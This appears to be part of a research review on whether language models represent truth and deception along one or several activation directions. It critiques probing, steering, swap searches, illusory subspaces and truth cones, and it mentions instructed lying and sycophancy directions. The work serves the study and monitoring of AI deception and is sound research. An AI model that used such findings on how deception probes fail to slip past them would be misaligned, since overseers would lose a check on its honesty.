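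Researchers could use Natarajan and colleagues' method to test for separate directions with little work. They could write ten prompt pairs for each of the 16 types, vary their wording and length, and attach the same facts to all of them. Each row of the contrast matrix would be the average difference for one type. The null spectrum would have to come from variation between prompt pairs of the same type, because hundreds of facts attached to one prompt pair still provide only one sample of its wording. If the types differed by more than rewording explains, the extra directions would be better evidence of separate kinds of instructed deception. Extending the result to uninstructed lies would require scenarios that reliably produce them, and Luikham found that Llama rarely fabricated anything unless instructed to.

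## Whether the model uses more than one direction

A probe can find information that the model's later layers never use. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) gives an example from grammar with sentences like "Anna promised Ben to leave", where the reader has to work out who is leaving. In a 14-billion-parameter model, a probe scored 1.000 while the model's own answers scored 0.792. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in Qwen3 14B. Probes could often identify the broader category a concept belonged to, but changing the activations along the same directions had little effect on the words the model predicted.

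Let g be the gradient of the model's output with respect to the activation x. Adding a small vector v to x changes the output by about g·v, so if v is perpendicular to g, it has almost no effect, however well a probe reads that direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a case close to this. Konrad and colleagues could decode the moral framing of a text from a model's activations, but the framing was nearly perpendicular to the direction behind the model's moral judgements and had no measurable effect on them.

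### Adding, removing and swapping

Researchers test whether the model uses a direction by changing the activations while the model runs and observing its behaviour. In the table, u is a unit vector, U and P are matrices that each have k perpendicular unit vectors as columns, and x′ is the activation from another input.

| Intervention | New activation | What a change in behaviour shows |
|---|---|---|
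| Adding a direction | x + αu | Moving along u can affect the output |
| Removing a subspace | x − UUᵀx | The output depends on something in the subspace |
| Swapping a component | x + PPᵀ(x′ − x) | Copying the subspace's values from x′ can affect the output |

A probe's direction may work poorly when added to the model's activations, even if the model uses the concept. *ChainSearch* (2026) makes this point about the correctness of a model's reasoning, and builds directions by other methods for comparison.

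When researchers remove a direction to test whether the model uses it, they must measure the model's behaviour afterwards. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues found a direction with a linear probe, removed it, and measured the change in the model's performance. Cho and colleagues instead measured how well a new probe could detect correctness after erasure, so their experiments do not show that the model needs the erased direction.

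Swapping says the most about the number of directions, because the researcher can vary k. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which k directions to swap:

1. Choose k and start with an arbitrary rotation of the activation space.
2. Run the model on two inputs, and copy the first k rotated coordinates from one run into the other.
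3. Compare the output with what it should be if the concept had taken its value from the other input.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the error, and repeat with many pairs.

The researcher still has to try different values of k. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this manual search with a learned mask that determines how many coordinates to swap.

### What "at most five dimensions" means

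If swapping five directions always gives the answer that the model gives for the other input, five are enough at that layer for those inputs. Five is an upper bound, since four might also be enough even if a search over four-dimensional subspaces fails, because gradient descent can miss a good solution. The bound also doesn't extend to untested inputs. If every test statement were affirmative, for example, the swap could succeed without a direction that the model needs for negated ones.

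The number of directions needed also depends on the layer. Just before the output, a single direction is always enough for a yes/no answer, because the difference between the scores for "Yes" and "No" is a linear function of the final activation, apart from a normalisation step. Copying the value along that direction therefore copies the answer. Finding that one direction is enough there doesn't show how earlier layers represent truth.

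Cho and colleagues ran their search on five models, using TruthfulQA and one layer per model. These are the AUCs:

| Model | One dimension | Best result | 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.751 | 0.762 (five dimensions) | 0.735 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.784 | 0.784 (one) | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.943 | 0.944 (three) | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.924 | 0.927 (three) | 0.906 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.909 | 0.916 (three) | 0.894 |

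The paper concludes that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect, because no model's results peaked above five. But the count is defined as the smallest number of dimensions that is enough, and one dimension came within 0.011 of the best result in every model. The results in the table fit one causal dimension at least as well as five.

Cho and colleagues trained the swap to flip the prediction of a classifier on stored activations, without running the rest of the model. The search therefore counts the directions that the classifier uses. If the classifier is linear, its output depends on a single direction, so swapping along that direction is always enough to give it the other input's value. The result is evidence about how few directions a classifier needs to detect correctness, but it doesn't limit how many the language model uses.

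In their steering experiment, they added a learned correctness direction to Qwen2-7B's activations while it answered 617 questions. Moving from the most negative to the most positive setting lowered the error rate from 0.61 to 0.52, while random and perpendicular vectors of the same length changed it by less than one percentage point. This is good evidence that the direction affects the model's answers, although the scoring was crude because it counted words shared with the reference answers. As Cho and colleagues point out, the experiment does not show how many directions the model uses.

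### How a learned swap can create an effect

DAS can find a direction that the model does not normally use, even though it runs the whole model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda explain how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but it does not affect later layers. The second can affect the answer, but it is zero for every statement. Copying the whole activation from a true statement into a false one changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which has no effect on the answer.

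If we now swap only along v = (1, 1)/√2, the part of the difference (2, 0) that lies along v is (1, 1), so the new activation is (0, 1). The swap changes the answer because it uses a difference in the first coordinate, which the model ignores, to activate the second, which is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real model on a task of completing sentences with the right name. They show that the problem also affects subspaces with more dimensions, so a larger k does not prevent it.

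Tanyel and Ayvaz's general account covers this case. For small changes, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of copying the whole activation. In the example, the part along v contributes +1 and the rest contributes −1, so the total is zero. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole if the rest has the opposite effect.

If the output always responds to the same direction, the largest effect of a one-dimensional swap, as a multiple of the effect of the whole, is

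½(1 + 1/cos θ),

where θ is the angle between that direction and the average change in the activation. Just before the output, the median angle in their tasks was about 80 degrees, for which the formula gives 3.3. DAS with its usual loss rewards larger effects, so it tends to find these directions. In six small models, its learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, the direction changed the output although copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of those effects were small.

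The tasks involved grammar, sentiment and factual recall, so these figures may not carry over to truth or deception. But the algebra does not depend on the concept, and the excess occurred in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had argued that illusions are less likely. An excess means that a large effect is poor evidence that the model normally uses a direction, though the direction may still be right.

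Testing on new examples does not remove this excess, because the geometry stays the same, but it does detect ordinary overfitting, a separate risk. Specifying five directions in Qwen2-7B's 3,584 coordinates takes 17,920 numbers, and Cho and colleagues had at most 1,280 examples per dataset. Theory predicted that more dimensions would produce larger effects on the training pairs, but Tanyel and Ayvaz found that this gain did not carry over to the test pairs on most tasks with more than two possible answers.

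They recommend comparing every learned swap with copying the whole activation at the same site, which needs no training. The dimension count is then the number of directions needed to match the effect of the whole activation, rather than the number that gives the highest score. Changing the loss also helps. When they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole activation, its effects stayed close to that target across sites.

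### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues tested whether their truth directions affect the answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. At layer 15, they added a fixed multiple of a direction and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

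The 14 domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increased the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5%. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which reduced the ratio by about 7%. The effects were larger when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer (about +0.10 and −0.11) and minimal when it favoured the wrong one. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the interventions changed the model's confidence but did not reliably change its answers.

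There are two possible explanations for this result. The first is that the questions test factual knowledge, which most of the domain-specific directions match, while the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy. The sycophancy direction did even more harm than the general one, which fits this explanation. The second is that the general direction is a sum of narrower ones, and only the narrower ones influence the output. In that case, a general probe would be useful for monitoring but not for steering.

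The second explanation fits the numbers less well. The general direction changed the output more than the average specific direction did, so the model does respond to it. The change went the wrong way because the probability of both answers increased, but that of the wrong answer increased more. The study reports no random-direction control, so it is unclear whether an arbitrary vector of the same length would also have changed the difference by 0.05.

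Even if all 14 effects are real, they do not show that the model uses 14 dimensions, because any direction that is not perpendicular to g changes the output a little.

### Cones of truth directions

A concept cone extends steering from one direction to many. It contains every combination

λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₖvₖ

in which no weight λ is negative, where v₁, …, vₖ are perpendicular unit vectors. The claim behind a cone is that every direction inside it changes the model's behaviour in the same way.

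Researchers used optimisation to search for truth cones of one to five dimensions in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with about 2 to 14 billion parameters, then tested directions sampled from inside each cone. They found cones in both model families. Intervening along the cones switched the models' yes/no answers to simple factual statements, though less often in smaller models. Removing the directions had little effect on responses to 200 unrelated instructions, with an average KL divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, zero if they are identical) of 0.026 to 0.045.

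These results are much stronger evidence that many directions can change the answer than that the model represents truth in several dimensions. In Gemma-2-9B, the class-mean difference had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the first axis of each cone and about 10⁻⁹ with the others. Values near 10⁻⁹ suggest that the search forced those other axes to be perpendicular to the class-mean difference, because even random directions are almost never that close to perpendicular. The researchers instead took the cosines as a sign of additional structure.

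### One mechanism behind several directions

Perpendicular directions can all act through the same downstream mechanism. If the later layers compute their answer from r·x alone, where x is the activation and r is a unit vector, the causal dimension is one. Five perpendicular unit vectors can each have a cosine of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 with r. Adding any of them to x raises r·x, and a step along one of them has the same effect as a step along r if it is 2.2 times as long. Any combination of them without negative weights also raises r·x, so the five vectors form a five-dimensional cone that steers the answer, although the model uses only one direction.

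Combinations with mixed signs would reveal whether the model uses more than one direction. Adding v₁ − v₂ doesn't change r·x, because the two contributions cancel, but the definition of a cone excludes this combination. A single r also cannot explain the results if v₁ changes answers to affirmative statements but not negated ones, and v₂ does the reverse.

Research on refusal raises the same issue. An earlier study claimed a single direction, while later work reported several directions and cones. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found that distinct directions act like one shared control.

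### Controls for an optimised cone

A large enough push in almost any direction can disturb a model and change some answers. Testing random vectors shows how often this happens, provided they move the activations as far as the learned direction does. A control for removing a direction must also match the length of the change. Removing a random unit vector usually changes almost nothing, because activations have only a small component along it, while removing a learned direction may change much more.

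A single random vector is not enough of a control for a steering experiment. In the experiment by Cho and colleagues, steering along the learned direction lowered Gemma-2-2B's error rate by 2.8 points, while steering along a random perpendicular direction raised it by 4.5. With 617 questions, differences of about three points can easily arise by chance. Testing many random vectors would show the full range of effects that random directions produce.

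Random vectors also understate what optimisation alone can achieve, because they haven't been optimised. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote a warning from CausalGym, a benchmark for methods like DAS, that DAS finds causal effects even in an untrained network. A fairer control for a truth cone would run the same optimisation on an arbitrary split of the statements, with the same number of directions and the same limit on their length.

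Because the format is yes/no, another possible explanation is that the vector simply favours "Yes". Such a vector would switch every "No" to "Yes", whatever the model represents about truth, and it might barely affect unrelated instructions that don't call for either word. Asking "Is this statement false?" would distinguish it from a truth direction, which should then push the answer towards "No".
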